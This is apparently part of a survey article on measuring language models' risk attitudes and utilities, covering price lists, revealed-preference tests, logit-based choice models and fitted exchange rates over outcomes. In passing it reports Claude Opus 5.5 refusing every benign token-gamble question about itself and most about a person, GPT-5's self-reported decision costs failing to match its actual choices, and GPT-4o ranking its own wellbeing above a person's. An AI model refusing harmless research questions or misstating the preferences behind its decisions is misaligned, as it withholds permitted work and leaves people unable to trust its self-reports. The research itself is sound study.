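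Caution does not consistently rise with the stakes for every model. On a separate grid of purely numerical gambles averaging 4 to 200, Mikaelson and colleagues found that Sonnet 5 stayed close to risk-neutral as the stakes rose, while Llama 4 Maverick grew more cautious. In the dollar experiment, the pattern was reversed for these two models.

Jia and colleagues, Marks and Vollberg, and Mikaelson and colleagues do not test how wealth affects a model's choices. None of them tells a model how much money it has and then changes that amount while keeping the gamble the same. Jia and colleagues come closest by giving the model $10 to play with on the list with losses, but they never vary the amount. In poker, players do run short of chips, and some models respond by playing fewer hands while others hardly respond at all. But a small stack also changes which bets are good, so poker doesn't isolate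 the effect of wealth.

The clean test would vary wealth and prize together. The table shows the certainty equivalents that three kinds of agent would give for even odds of the prize or nothing:

| | $100 prize, wealth $1,000 | $100 prize, wealth $100,000 | $10,000 prize, wealth $1,000 | $10,000 prize, wealth $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARA, α = 0.01 per dollar | $38 | $38 | $69 | $69 |
| Logarithmic utility over total wealth | $49 | $50 | $2,317 | $4,881 |
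| Plain caution: 24% off the average | $38 | $38 | $3,800 | $3,800 |

The CARA agent and the plainly cautious one look identical when the only prize is $100, but a larger prize separates them. Side payments depend on whether the model's caution changes with its wealth, which can be tested only by varying that wealth.

### Caution as borrowed advice

Models learn from text that contains a lot of financial advice, most of which recommends prudence. A model might turn down gambles because a responsible adviser would recommend doing so, and not because of a utility curve. If so, its caution should depend on whose money is at stake and how the prompt describes the situation, even when the payoffs stay the same. Neither would matter if the model's choices followed a single utility curve over the payoffs.

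In the token experiment, five of the nine models were more cautious when choosing for a person than for themselves, and Kimi K3 gave up almost two more tokens when choosing for a person. Mikaelson and colleagues also wrote thirteen realistic scenarios, including crop choice, a subway extension and an AI system's computing budget. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash treated nearly all of them as arithmetic problems. However, both became strongly cautious in the investing scenario, where the model manages a pension fund for teachers and chooses between a steady return and an even chance of 12% or 2% a year. They cited fiduciary duty and retirement security in their explanations.

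However, the prompt asks the model to estimate what the person would want, and people are risk-averse, so some caution on their behalf is correct and extra caution isn't necessarily a matter of tone. If anything, the models are not cautious enough. The human sample in Jia and colleagues would value even odds of 20 tokens or nothing at about 4.5 tokens, while the most cautious model here gave a value of 7.76 for gambles with the same average.

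Llama 4 Maverick's explanations on the purely numerical gambles more directly support the idea that the model answers as if giving advice. Mikaelson and colleagues interpret them as showing that the model treats the decision-maker's attitude to risk as missing information and fills in a neutral or cautious default, depending on the stakes. On that reading, caution rises with the stakes because the model changes what it assumes about someone else. They suggest similar explanations for the frontier models, which may be copying the way people become more cautious as real stakes grow, or may have learned from safety training to be careful when more is at risk.

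Some of the strongest caution appears in scenarios with no client, so borrowed advice can't explain all of it. In one scenario, the model is an AI system that can either accept a fixed number of decisions out of every 100 to make without human review, or gamble on an even chance of getting 80 or 10. Claude Opus 5 took a sure 14 over the gamble, which averages 45. It explained that it doesn't value independent decisions for their own sake and that a framework that might contain errors is a bad one to work under. If that explanation is accurate, the choice isn't risk aversion, because a price list measures risk aversion only if the agent wants more of what is offered, and this model might prefer less.

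Claude Opus 5.5 can't be measured this way because it refused every question in which it would receive the tokens itself, even when they stood for nothing, and 69% of those in which a person would receive them. Opus 5 refused none of the questions in either group.

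## Tests of whether choices follow any utility function

A curve-fitting program will return a γ for almost any set of choices, including random ones. The fitting assumes that a utility function exists, so the coefficients from the gambling experiments can't show that a model has one. Economists have a separate test that needs no formula for the curve and only checks whether choices contradict each other.

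### Two baskets that no utility function can explain

Suppose an agent spends $100 a week on meat and tomatoes. In the first week, meat costs $10 a kilo and tomatoes cost $5, and the agent buys 8 kilos of meat and 4 of tomatoes. In the second week the prices swap, and it buys 4 kilos of meat and 8 of tomatoes.

In the first week, though, the second basket would have cost only $80. The agent could have bought it and $20 of extra food but chose the first basket, so it must prefer the first. In the second week, the first basket would have cost $80, so by the same reasoning the agent must prefer the second. No utility function in which more food is better allows both choices, whatever its curvature.

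Economists call this a violation of the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP). The axiom also rules out longer loops, in which the agent ranks one basket above a second, the second above a third, and the third above the first. An agent that bought more of whatever was cheap would have satisfied the axiom. If it had bought 4 kilos of meat and 12 of tomatoes in the first week, and the reverse in the second, each basket would have cost $140 in the other week, so the choices would not have contradicted each other.

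In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved that, conversely, choices that satisfy the axiom always fit some utility function that is continuous, increasing and concave. Andrews (2026) points out in *Revealed Rationality* that once a set of choices passes, no further test of the same choices can rule out such a function. But Afriat's function is concave even if the agent's real one isn't, so passing is no evidence of diminishing marginal utility.

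The usual measure of how close choices come to being consistent is the critical cost efficiency index (CCEI), which runs from 0 to 1. It is the largest share of each budget that an analyst can count as available without finding a contradiction. In the example it is 0.8, because with less than $80 to spend, the agent couldn't have afforded either basket in the week when it bought the other. A score of 1 means the choices contain no contradictions, except possibly when a rejected basket costs exactly the whole budget.

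A model could get a high score by following a simple rule, without weighing one good against the other. An agent that always spends half its money on each good gets a perfect score, because this maximises ln(meat) + ln(tomatoes). An agent that spends everything on the cheaper good also gets a perfect score. Passing also doesn't show that an agent's utility is quasilinear, since an agent with logarithmic utility for money would pass too.

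### Budget experiments since 2023

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, gave this test to GPT-3.5-Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. In each of four domains, the model divided 100 points between two goods 25 times, at varying exchange rates. The pairs of goods were two risky assets; money today and money in a month; money for itself and money for a stranger; and meat and tomatoes. The model repeated each set of 25 decisions 100 times, for a total of 10,000 decisions. For comparison, 347 people from a representative US sample took part in a parallel experiment.

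GPT's average score was above 0.997 in every domain, higher than the human subjects' scores. Its consistency did not change with more randomness in its answers or with instructions to act as a woman, an elderly person or someone with an elementary school education.

The model's consistency depended on how Chen and colleagues described the prices. They normally wrote "1 point = X units" of a good. When they wrote "Y points = 1 unit" instead, the budgets stayed the same but consistency dropped significantly. A model that simply put more points wherever it saw the bigger number would produce this pattern, because the bigger number marks the better deal in the first format and the worse deal in the second. In the second format, such a model would buy more of the expensive good, which is the mistake in the meat example. Consistency also fell when the model had to pick from 11 listed options instead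 of naming its own split.

*When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) repeated the risk and sharing tasks with four later models. In the risk task, only one of the two accounts paid out, each with a 50% chance.

| Average CCEI | Risk | Sharing with a stranger |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.994 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.980 | 0.994 |
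| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.953 | 0.968 |
| People, across several experiments | 0.881–0.980 | 0.860–0.967 |

Putting all 25 tasks into one prompt, or replacing free answers with 21 listed options, shouldn't affect choices. Both changes lowered the scores of Llama and Qwen, but not those of the two larger models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek. So the fragility that Chen and colleagues found with listed options looks partly like a weakness of small or early models. However, Wang and colleagues didn't repeat the change in how prices were described.

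None of the 14 personas tested changed the consistency scores. In other games, such as splitting money with a stranger, persona instructions did change what the models chose. A model can therefore be consistent in each role and still have different preferences in different roles. However, a 2025 study by Wen, which Andrews cites, found that expert personas such as "economist" substantially reduced consistency, so the evidence on whether personas affect consistency is mixed.

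In *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (2024), Seror applied the same axiom outside economics. The models answered a moral survey many times, each time from a different but overlapping set of permitted answers, and Seror checked their choices for contradictions.

Andrews considers tests with two goods and 25 budgets fairly undemanding. Language models don't get tired, so experimenters could use many more goods and thousands of budgets. Choices in the risk task could also be tested for expected utility, which is stricter than GARP. An agent can satisfy GARP while valuing money in the two accounts by unrelated rules, but expected utility requires one utility curve for money and fixed probabilities for the accounts. Andrews found no study that had applied this test to a language model, so near-perfect GARP scores in the risk task don't establish that any model maximises expected utility.

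Andrews proposes using such tests in training, by penalising a model in proportion to its contradictions. This needs no human labels, only the model's own answers to made-up problems, and it would protect people who delegate decisions to the model. A model that gives rain a 60% chance and no rain a 60% chance would pay $1.20 for two bets that together always return $1. Similarly, a trader can sell an agent with contradictory preferences a series of swaps that leaves it holding what it started with, but with less money. But the penalty doesn't depend on the model's goals, and Andrews says a perfectly consistent model could have terrible ones.

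### Why choosing a token resembles choosing by utility

Budget tests use only the model's choices. For models with public weights, Buchanan and Foster found a way to examine the scores underlying those choices.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It first gives every token in its vocabulary a score, the logit, and then picks token i with probability

P(i) = exp(u_i/τ) / Σ exp(u_j/τ)

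Here u_i is the token's logit, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and τ is the temperature, a setting that makes the choice more random as it rises. Economists know this formula from a random utility model that Daniel McFadden published in 1972. In that model, each option has a fixed utility, chance adds a separate shock to each, and the agent takes the option with the highest total:

U_i = u_i + τ × ε_i

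If the shocks ε follow a Gumbel distribution, the two descriptions give exactly the same probabilities. The proof first holds ε_i, the shock to option i, fixed. Option i is then chosen if every other shock ε_j is smaller than (u_i − u_j)/τ + ε_i. Because the shocks are independent, the probability of this is a product with one factor for each other option. Averaging that product over the distribution of ε_i gives the first formula.

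With two options and a temperature of 1, the chance of choosing A is 1/(1 + exp(−(u_A − u_B))). A logit gap (u_A − u_B) of 0 gives a 50% chance, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Buchanan and Foster could read this gap directly from a single run of an open model, whereas an economist who studies people has to estimate it from hundreds of choices.

The equivalence holds for every token a model writes, including the word "flour" in a recipe, so it doesn't by itself show that the logits measure a preference. They do so only if they assign an option the same value when its label, its position or the other options change.

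### From logit gaps to a risk coefficient

Buchanan and Foster asked models to choose between two options for "your annual financial portfolio" and to reply only with A or B. Each option had an expected return μ between 2% and 18% and a standard deviation σ between 10% and 55%. The prompt described no client or goal, so the experiment measured default preferences.

To turn the answers into a coefficient, they assumed that the model values a portfolio at

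V = μ − β × (μ² + σ²)

where a positive β means risk aversion. The logit gap between A and B should then be κ × (Δμ − βΔR), where Δ is the difference between the portfolios, R is μ² + σ², and κ is the number of logits that one unit of V is worth. A regression of the gaps on Δμ and ΔR gives two slopes, κ and −κβ. Dividing the second by the first and changing the sign leaves β.

Suppose one portfolio has a 6% return and a standard deviation of 10%, and another has an 11% return and a standard deviation of 30%. Their values of R are 136 and 1,021, so the riskier portfolio's return is 5 points higher and its R is 885 higher. An agent chooses the riskier portfolio if β is below 5/885, or about 0.0057. By the estimates in the table below, eight of the twelve models would choose it, while Ministral 3, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 and GPT-4o would choose the safer one.

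Buchanan and Foster could not get logits in the same way from the five proprietary models, so they presented each of 400 menus 20 times in each order and estimated the same coefficients from how often the model chose each option. The γ column lists 200β, which is the relative risk aversion that this formula implies at a return of zero if the invested sum is the agent's entire wealth.

| | Identical options | Transitivity | Irrelevant option | β | γ, roughly |
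|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.001 | 0.983 | 0.322 | 0.0033 | 0.7 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.014 | 0.957 | 0.644 | 0.0031 | 0.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.000 | 0.968 | 0.122 | 0.0045 | 0.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.797 | 0.986 | 0.327 | 0.0079 | 1.6 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.088 | 0.994 | 0.824 | 0.0114 | 2.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.994 | 0.920 | 0.0091 | 1.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.269 | 1.000 | 0.763 | 0.0048 | 1.0 |
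| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.072 | 0.857 | 0.498 | 0.004 | 0.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.503 | 0.005 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 0.009 | 1.000 | 0.301 | 0.007 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.008 | 1.000 | 0.586 | 0.004 | 0.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.000 | 0.987 | 0.802 | 0.004 | 0.8 |

All twelve coefficients are positive, and the largest is almost four times the smallest. Even Qwen 3 8B is risk-averse by this measure, although it valued the token gambles of Mikaelson and colleagues at almost exactly their average payoff.

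The quadratic formula may explain some of the difference between models. It implies that an agent benefits less and less from extra return until, above 1/(2β), more return makes it worse off. For Ministral that point is 44%, which a portfolio with a standard deviation of 55% would often exceed. The formula is a convenient approximation, not a literal description of preferences, and Ministral's β fell to 0.0043 when Buchanan and Foster reworded the question. The coefficients also can't show how the models' caution depends on wealth, because the portfolios have percentage returns and no dollar amounts.

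### Orderly rankings

The models did very well on some of the tests. When one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk, every model gave it the higher probability every time. When Buchanan and Foster gradually improved a portfolio from worse than a fixed alternative to better than it, every model also passed through a point of indifference, as a smooth utility function requires.

The transitivity column gives the share of three-way comparisons in which a model that ranked A above B and B above C also ranked A above C. Most models scored above 0.95. The exception was Claude Haiku 4.5, which failed about one comparison in seven.

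### What a label is worth

The column for identical options comes from menus in which A and B were the same portfolio. An unbiased model would choose each label half the time and score 1. A score of 0 means the model always chose the same label. Six of the twelve models scored below 0.01. All the open models except Gemma 4 tended to favour the first option.

Data in Buchanan and Foster's appendix suggest that the models' position bias has economic consequences, although they write in their main text that it has none, since it makes no difference which of two identical portfolios a model picks. They showed the open models each pair of portfolios twice, with the positions swapped, and counted how often a model chose the same position both times. This never happened when one portfolio was plainly better, but it happened in 14% of pairs where a higher return came with more risk, and in 42% of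 pairs where the two portfolios were equally good by the fitted formula. For Llama 3.1 70B the last figure was 59%.

The bias can be converted into units of return by dividing the logit bonus for the first position by the number of logits that an extra percentage point of return adds. The result is a little over two percentage points for Qwen 3 14B and around five for Llama 3.1 8B, so Llama would give up about five points of expected return to choose option A. Llama still had the best score of the twelve on identical options, because its logit gaps are so small that a bias of this size barely changes its probabilities.

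Experimenters can remove most of the bias by asking every question in both orders and taking half the difference between the two logit gaps. If content adds 2 logits in favour of a portfolio and the first position adds 1, the gap between the first and second options is 3 when that portfolio comes first and −1 after the swap, and half the difference is 2. Agents at work normally answer only once, so their choices don't get this correction. Subtracting a single estimated position bonus from every gap wouldn't be safe either, because the average bonus for Qwen 3 8B changed from favouring A to favouring B when Buchanan and Foster drew a different sample of menus.

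### A third option nobody should want

The weakest results came from a test of the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Buchanan and Foster added a portfolio C with less return and more risk than both A and B. Adding C should not change the odds of choosing A over B. A score of 1 means that the odds stay the same, and a score of 0.5 means that they change by a factor of 3. Gemma 4 scored 0.122, which corresponds to a factor of about 15.

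A language model that fails this test can still have a utility function. If it chooses A over B at odds of 3 to 1 and then at 10 to 1, it prefers A both times. But the failure does mean that the odds aren't a fixed scale of how much better A is, as they would be in a random utility model of this kind.

The scores also depend on the size of a model's logit gaps. Gemma 4 has the largest gaps of the open models and the worst score, while Llama 3.1 8B has the smallest gaps and the best score. If the third option shifted every pair by the same amount, Gemma's score would correspond to about 2 percentage points of return and Llama's to about 4, which would reverse their order. Buchanan and Foster trained three versions of Llama that differed only in the scale of their target logit gaps, and found that making the gaps four times larger cut the score from 0.948 to 0.496.

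They also argue that models that are more sensitive to labels tend to be more sensitive to a third option. Across the twelve models in the table, however, the two scores are at best weakly correlated (about 0.24).

### Why prices need more than a ranking

A stable ranking is enough for an agent that only has to pick the better option, but setting side payments requires knowing how much better that option is. Suppose a model speaks for Group A in the maintenance example, and an analyst estimates its values from its choice odds, knowing that each dollar is worth 0.05 logits to it. If the model favours Monday over Tuesday by 3 to 1, Monday is worth ln(3)/0.05, or about $22, more than Tuesday. If adding a hopeless third night moves those odds to 10 to 1, the estimate rises to about $46. If Group B values Tuesday at $30 more than Monday, adding the third night changes the outcome from Tuesday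 to Monday, even though the model preferred Monday throughout.

A price list is more robust than this because it measures only the amount at which the model becomes indifferent. That amount doesn't change if the third option multiplies all the logit gaps by the same factor, since a gap of zero stays at zero, but it does change if the third option adds a constant to the gap. The independence score can't distinguish between these two cases.

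Buchanan and Foster find it somewhat reassuring that the instability affects choices only near indifference. For pricing, however, instability there is the most harmful kind, because a price is by definition a point of indifference. When listing an option first makes it several percentage points more likely to be chosen, a search for that point will give a different price in each order.

### Reasoning before the choice

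All of these measurements concern a single token that the model writes without reasoning beforehand. Buchanan and Foster compare it to a snap judgement and excluded reasoning models from their sample. The coefficient therefore describes a model's attitude before it has worked through the question. A model negotiating a payment would usually reason first, and the strongest current models do so routinely.

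As a check, they asked four small open models to explain their reasoning before they answered:

| | β without reasoning | β with reasoning | Position bonus in logits, without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0091 | 0.0050 | 0.17 | 2.63 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.0114 | 0.0065 | 0.38 | 1.52 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0079 | 0.0097 | 0.72 | 2.13 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.0031 | 0.0039 | 0.30 | −1.14 |

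Reasoning made two models less risk-averse and two slightly more risk-averse. It also increased position bias in all four, even after adjusting for their choices becoming more decisive. Reasoning therefore does not always fix position bias. However, these models have 8 or 9 billion parameters, and a stronger model might well use the extra text to calculate instead of to justify the first option.

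### Setting the coefficient by training

Buchanan and Foster also trained Llama 3.1 8B to have a risk attitude they chose. For each training menu, they calculated the logit gap that an agent with the target β would have and adjusted the model's weights to bring its gap closer to that value. They also penalised the model for favouring options by their position, reacting to a clearly inferior third option, or answering with anything except the permitted letters.

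The trained model's β on new menus was 0.000087 for a target of 0.0001, which is almost risk-neutral, and 0.00456 for a target of 0.0045. Buchanan and Foster write that both targets fall within the 95% confidence intervals. Going by their standard errors, both fall outside, but the differences are too small to matter in practice.

The trained models also scored above 0.98 on identical options, compared with 0.836 before, so label bias is not inevitable in language models. An earlier version of the training, without most of the additional penalties, hit the same β targets but scored only 0.355 and 0.587 on the third-option test. So a model can have the intended risk coefficient even when the strength of its preferences depends on an option it should ignore. The new menus were portfolio choices in the same format, so the experiment doesn't show that the trained risk attitude carries over to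 a salary negotiation or an auction.

### Splitting money and accepting jobs

Researchers have also tried to infer utilities from less artificial decisions. In *What Do LLMs Want?* (2026), Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues studied ten open models. They began with a game in which one player divides a pot of money and gains nothing by sharing. Most models gave away about half.

A utility function can explain equal sharing if the agent dislikes inequality. Each dollar the agent gives away narrows the gap between the players by two dollars, so it will share equally if it values narrowing the gap by one dollar at more than 50 cents. Cook and colleagues estimated a stronger dislike of inequality than experiments usually find in people. Such an agent doesn't fit the standard theory of side payments, because its utility depends on the other party's money as well as its own.

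But when the same problem was presented as a currency trade, the models moved towards keeping everything. Their written reasoning suggests that this was partly because they no longer recognised a famous experiment. If so, some of their original fairness came from recalling how people behave in such games.

In a second task, the model played an unemployed worker who receives a daily benefit and one job offer a day, and who earns the offered wage for life after accepting. Suppose the benefit is $50 and offers are equally likely to be $100 or $110. A worker who turns down $100 to wait for $110 must value a dollar tomorrow at more than 91 cents today, because below that value the lost income outweighs the chance of a better wage. The lowest wage a model accepts therefore shows how patient it is, if the model has a clear cut-off.

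The models were told to maximise their lifetime income, so wages below the benefit should have been easy to refuse, but nearly all the models accepted some of them. Larger models did so less often, but the two reasoning versions of Microsoft's Phi 4 did so more often than the ordinary version. Cook and colleagues could calculate a discount factor from many of the answers, but some fitted no level of patience, and some suggested inconsistent preferences.

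### The costs behind a diagnosis

A decision about an uncertain fact depends on both beliefs and preferences. A doctor who orders treatment may think illness is likely, or may think it unlikely but dread missing it. To separate the two, a researcher has to measure both, as Yamin, Tang and colleagues did in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026). They gave four models cases of possible heart disease, diabetes, childhood fever and infant crying. They asked each model for the probability of illness in one conversation, and in another asked it to diagnose illness, diagnose no illness or defer the decision.

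If the penalty is 1 for a false alarm, 4 for a missed illness and 0.5 for a deferral, the best policy is to rule out illness when its probability is below 12.5%, diagnose it above 50%, and defer in between. Yamin and colleagues inferred the penalties from each language model's decisions, using a random utility model to find the ones that best explained them. They then checked how many of the decisions those penalties reproduced. They also asked the language models directly what penalties they would use.

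| Share of decisions that the costs reproduce | Costs fitted to decisions | Costs the model reports | Fitted, with the model's own probability in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 82% | 24% | 87% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 75% | 58% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73% | 41% | 95% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | 55% | 85% |

Some models deferred almost every time in some domains. A constant answer is easy to reproduce, so this may partly explain the good figures in the first column.

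The last column shows that reminding GPT-5 of a probability it had itself stated made its decisions perfectly consistent with one set of costs, but the costs differed from before. With a probability in the prompt, all the models behaved as if deferring had a higher cost. This is the more troubling result because the reminder should have changed only the models' beliefs, if anything, but it changed their apparent preferences.

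Yamin and colleagues confirmed this by supplying the true probabilities. They predicted how much each model's decisions would improve if its beliefs became accurate and its costs stayed fixed. The predictions had a correlation of −0.26 with the actual improvement. After they re-estimated the costs from the new decisions, the correlation rose to 0.75.

Telling a model which costs to use usually moved its fitted costs in the right direction, but they often fell short of the target or overshot it. GPT-5 with high reasoning was the most likely to land near the target, but its fitted costs still moved the wrong way in an eighth of the settings.

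For side payments, the biggest concern is the models' own reports, because VCG relies on each party to report what the outcomes are worth to it. The costs that GPT-5 reported with minimal reasoning matched fewer than a quarter of its decisions, while a random choice among the three actions would match a third. A model like that could report in good faith and still misstate the preferences that govern its decisions.

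## Utilities fitted to choices between outcomes

Setting side payments requires a scale that covers both money and the outcomes it is meant to compensate for. Choices between gambles or portfolios don't provide one because they involve only money. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried to build such a scale for 23 language models by having them choose between hundreds of unrelated outcomes. Several later studies have reused the method.

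### From forced choices to a scale

The experiment uses 500 short descriptions of outcomes. Some involve the model itself, such as receiving a kayak, receiving $500,000 or becoming a fry cook at McDonald's. Others concern the world, such as a 10% fall in global poverty or an asteroid that devastates the Earth. Each prompt presents two outcomes, labelled A and B, and the model must reply with only the letter of the "implied state of the world" it would prefer. This is a forced choice, so the model has to pick one even if it has no view. The prompt contains no goal, persona or user, so the answers reflect the model's default preferences.

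Mazeika and colleagues ask a model about each pair they test 20 times, ten in each order, and record how often it chooses each outcome. Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs, so they test only some of them. They begin with a random selection, fit provisional scores, and then add pairs of outcomes that have close scores and have appeared in few comparisons so far. By default they cover about 9,000 pairs, which requires about 180,000 answers per model.

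To turn win rates into utilities, they fit a Thurstonian model. This is a random utility model, like the one that matches a language model's choice of tokens, but its noise follows the normal distribution. Each time the agent considers an outcome o, the utility U(o) is a fresh draw:

U(o) ~ N(μ(o), σ²(o))

Here μ(o) is the outcome's average utility, and the variance σ²(o) measures how much the draws differ from each other. If the draws for x and y are independent, their difference has a mean of μ(x) − μ(y) and a variance of σ²(x) + σ²(y), so

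P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. The fitting program looks for the means and variances that best reproduce the win rates. If both variances are 0.5, an outcome with a mean 1 higher than its rival's wins 84% of the time, and one with a mean 2 higher wins 98% of the time.

Fitted utilities, like those in expected-utility theory, have no natural unit or zero point, so *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) rescales each set before comparing them. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) instead fixes every variance at 1. The distance between two outcomes' utilities then depends on the noise in the model's answers, and is large if the model nearly always picks the same outcome and small if its answers vary.

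### Orderly answers in larger models

The 23 models ranged from small open ones to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok 2, all released in 2024. Mazeika and colleagues found that models with higher scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, gave more consistent answers. The chance that a model's preferences among three randomly drawn outcomes formed a cycle (x over y, y over z, but z over x) fell below 1% in the largest models.

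The fitted utilities also became better at predicting choices that the fit had not used. The version of the paper presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025 compares GPT-4o with a program that answers at random:

| | Random answers | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 58.7% | 90.3% |
| Unused pairs predicted correctly | 50.3% | 92.0% |
| Logarithm of the cycle rate | −0.484 | −1.61 |

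Confidence is the share of answers that go to the more popular option. It usually exceeds 50% even when answers are random, because 20 random answers rarely split evenly. If the logarithms are to base 10, GPT-4o's cycle rate is about 2.5%, so the figure of under 1% must refer to other models.

Random triads are also a fairly easy test. A model that can tell a catastrophe from a gift and a large gift from a small one will avoid most cycles, even if its choices between items such as kayaks and coffee mugs are inconsistent. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* uses a harder test, drawing triads of adjacent outcomes in the fitted ranking, where contradictions are most likely.

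Mazeika and colleagues then tested expected utility. They added lotteries such as "50% chance of $100, 50% chance of $0" to the comparisons, fitted a utility for each lottery, and compared it with the average utility of its prizes, weighted by probability. The average error fell from about 1.0 in the weakest models to about 0.3 in the strongest, on a scale where most utilities lie between −3 and 3. They also tested cases where the model had to supply the probabilities itself. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election should equal the average utility of the possible Democratic winners, weighted by their chances. The error was again smaller in stronger models.

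Finally, they asked open questions, such as which one painting the model would save from a fire at the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time, while Llama 3.1 8B did so 36.6% of the time. The answers to open questions therefore agree fairly well with the fitted utilities. This agreement is weaker evidence of how the models would act, since the questions were hypothetical.

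### Logarithmic curves and exchange rates

The method can also compare different quantities of a good. Each outcome is then N units of something, such as lives saved in a particular country or years of healthy life for a particular person. The Thurstonian fit gives each quantity its own mean, without assuming that more is better. Mazeika and colleagues then draw a curve through the means for each good:

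U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

The reported fit is often very good, but goods with an average squared error above 0.05 are excluded, so the good fit of the rest is partly a result of selection.

Under this formula, multiplying the number of units by a given factor always adds the same utility. Going from 1 unit to 10 adds a × ln(10), or about 2.3a, and so does going from 100 to 1,000. At N units, one more unit adds about a/N. If the fitted scale measures value, this is the same curvature as CRRA with γ = 1.

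Setting two curves equal gives the number of units of X that the model finds as good as N_Y units of Y:

N_X = exp((b_Y − b_X)/a_X) × N_Y^(a_Y/a_X)

When the two goods have the same slope a, the exponent on N_Y is 1 and the exchange rate is the same at every quantity. When the slopes differ, the rate changes with quantity. Suppose X has a = 1 and b = 0, while Y has a = 0.8 and b = 1. One unit of Y is then as good as 2.7 units of X, and 100 units of Y are as good as 108 units of X. But 1,000 units of Y are as good as only 683 units of X, so Y is the less valuable good at that quantity. An exchange rate for such a pair is therefore meaningless without a stated quantity.

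The paper's best-known results are exchange rates of this kind. Mazeika and colleagues write that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan, and roughly ten Christian lives for one atheist life. The model also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

Even with equal slopes, a rate of ten to one compares whole groups and doesn't apply to each additional person. If the curves measure value and 1,000 people in each country are already safe, saving one more adds about a/1,000 in either country. The preference for Japan comes entirely from the constant b, which doesn't affect the value added by saving one more person.

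### Value or sense of number

A logarithmic curve could also come from an agent whose utility isn't curved at all. Imagine an agent that values every life saved equally, so that 1,000 lives are worth exactly 100 times as much as 10. It judges totals imprecisely, with a typical error of about 50% whatever the size of the total, and picks the option that seems larger. The logarithm of its judged total is then the logarithm of the true total plus normal noise, with a standard deviation s of 0.5. If it values one unit of X at v_X and one unit of Y at v_Y, it chooses X with probability

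Φ(ln(v_X × N_X / (v_Y × N_Y)) / (√2 × s))

This is exactly a Thurstonian model with means of ln(N) + ln(v). The agent chooses 20 units over 10 about 84% of the time, and 2,000 over 1,000 equally often. A researcher who fitted utilities to these choices would find a perfect logarithmic curve, even though the value the agent places on each additional life never falls.

The fitted exchange rate would be correct for this agent and would hold for each additional unit, unlike the rate for an agent with truly logarithmic utility. Choices between sure outcomes can't distinguish the two agents, but their prices would be very different. Suppose both would pay $1,000 to raise the number of lives saved from 10 to 20. The agent with straight-line utility would pay $100,000 to raise it from 1,000 to 2,000 (ignoring limits on its budget), while the agent with logarithmic utility would again pay only $1,000.

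Lotteries can distinguish the two agents. The agent with logarithmic utility finds even odds of saving 10 or 1,000 people exactly as good as saving 100 for certain, while the other finds them as good as saving 505 for certain. In the expected-utility test of Mazeika and colleagues, the second agent would show a gap of a × ln(5.05), or about 1.6a, between the lottery's fitted utility and the average fitted utility of its two outcomes.

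The shrinking error in that test is therefore some evidence that the larger models' utility scale reflects value. But the reported error averages over many kinds of lottery, and the published results don't give separate figures for lotteries over quantities of one good. If a is 0.1, the gap would be only 0.16, which could easily go unnoticed in an average error of 0.3.

Choices between money gambles are evidence against logarithmic utility, at least for newer models. Logarithmic utility over the prize implies a 13% discount for risk on even odds of $5 or $15, and the same percentage when both prizes are scaled up by the same factor. In the dollar experiment of Mikaelson and colleagues, the frontier models' discounts started lower and grew with the stakes. A logarithmic fit to choices between certain outcomes is therefore weak evidence of diminishing marginal value, though GPT-4o's curve over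 wellbeing may still reflect more than how it compares numbers.

### Money in the list of outcomes

The outcome list includes 17 sums of money, from $1 to $100 million, each "to use however you want". A researcher could fit a curve to the utilities of these sums, but Mazeika and colleagues don't report one. The logarithmic fits they show are for GPT-4o's preferences over wellbeing.

Mazeika and colleagues' one experiment devoted to money measures time discounting. The model chooses between $1,000 now and another sum after 1 to 60 months, and the sum at which it is indifferent gives its discount rate. GPT-4o's answers fit a hyperbolic curve closely and an exponential one poorly. The researchers calculate the discount by dividing $1,000 by the later sum, which assumes that utility is linear in money. If $2,000 in a year is as good as $1,000 today, their method gives a discount factor of 0.5.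 With square-root utility, the factor would be 0.71, so a model can look impatient merely because it values each additional dollar less.

Even a well-fitted curve over all 17 sums wouldn't show whether a model's preferences are quasilinear. The prompts never mention how much money the model already has, so they can't reveal a wealth effect. They also never combine an outcome with a payment, as an offer of "Tuesday plus $60" would.

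### Indifference, news and personas

A forced choice produces an answer even when the model has no preference. In such cases, GPT-4o often answered A regardless of the order in which the two options were listed, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet often answered B. Critics took this as a sign that the models lack real preferences. Mazeika and colleagues reply that picking the same letter in both orders is how a model expresses indifference when it can't say so. For example, when choosing between a car and a sum of money, GPT-4o took the car in both orders at $1,000 and the money in both orders at $10,000, but at $3,000 it answered A both times. They also show that averaging the two orders makes the fitted utilities much better at predicting other choices.

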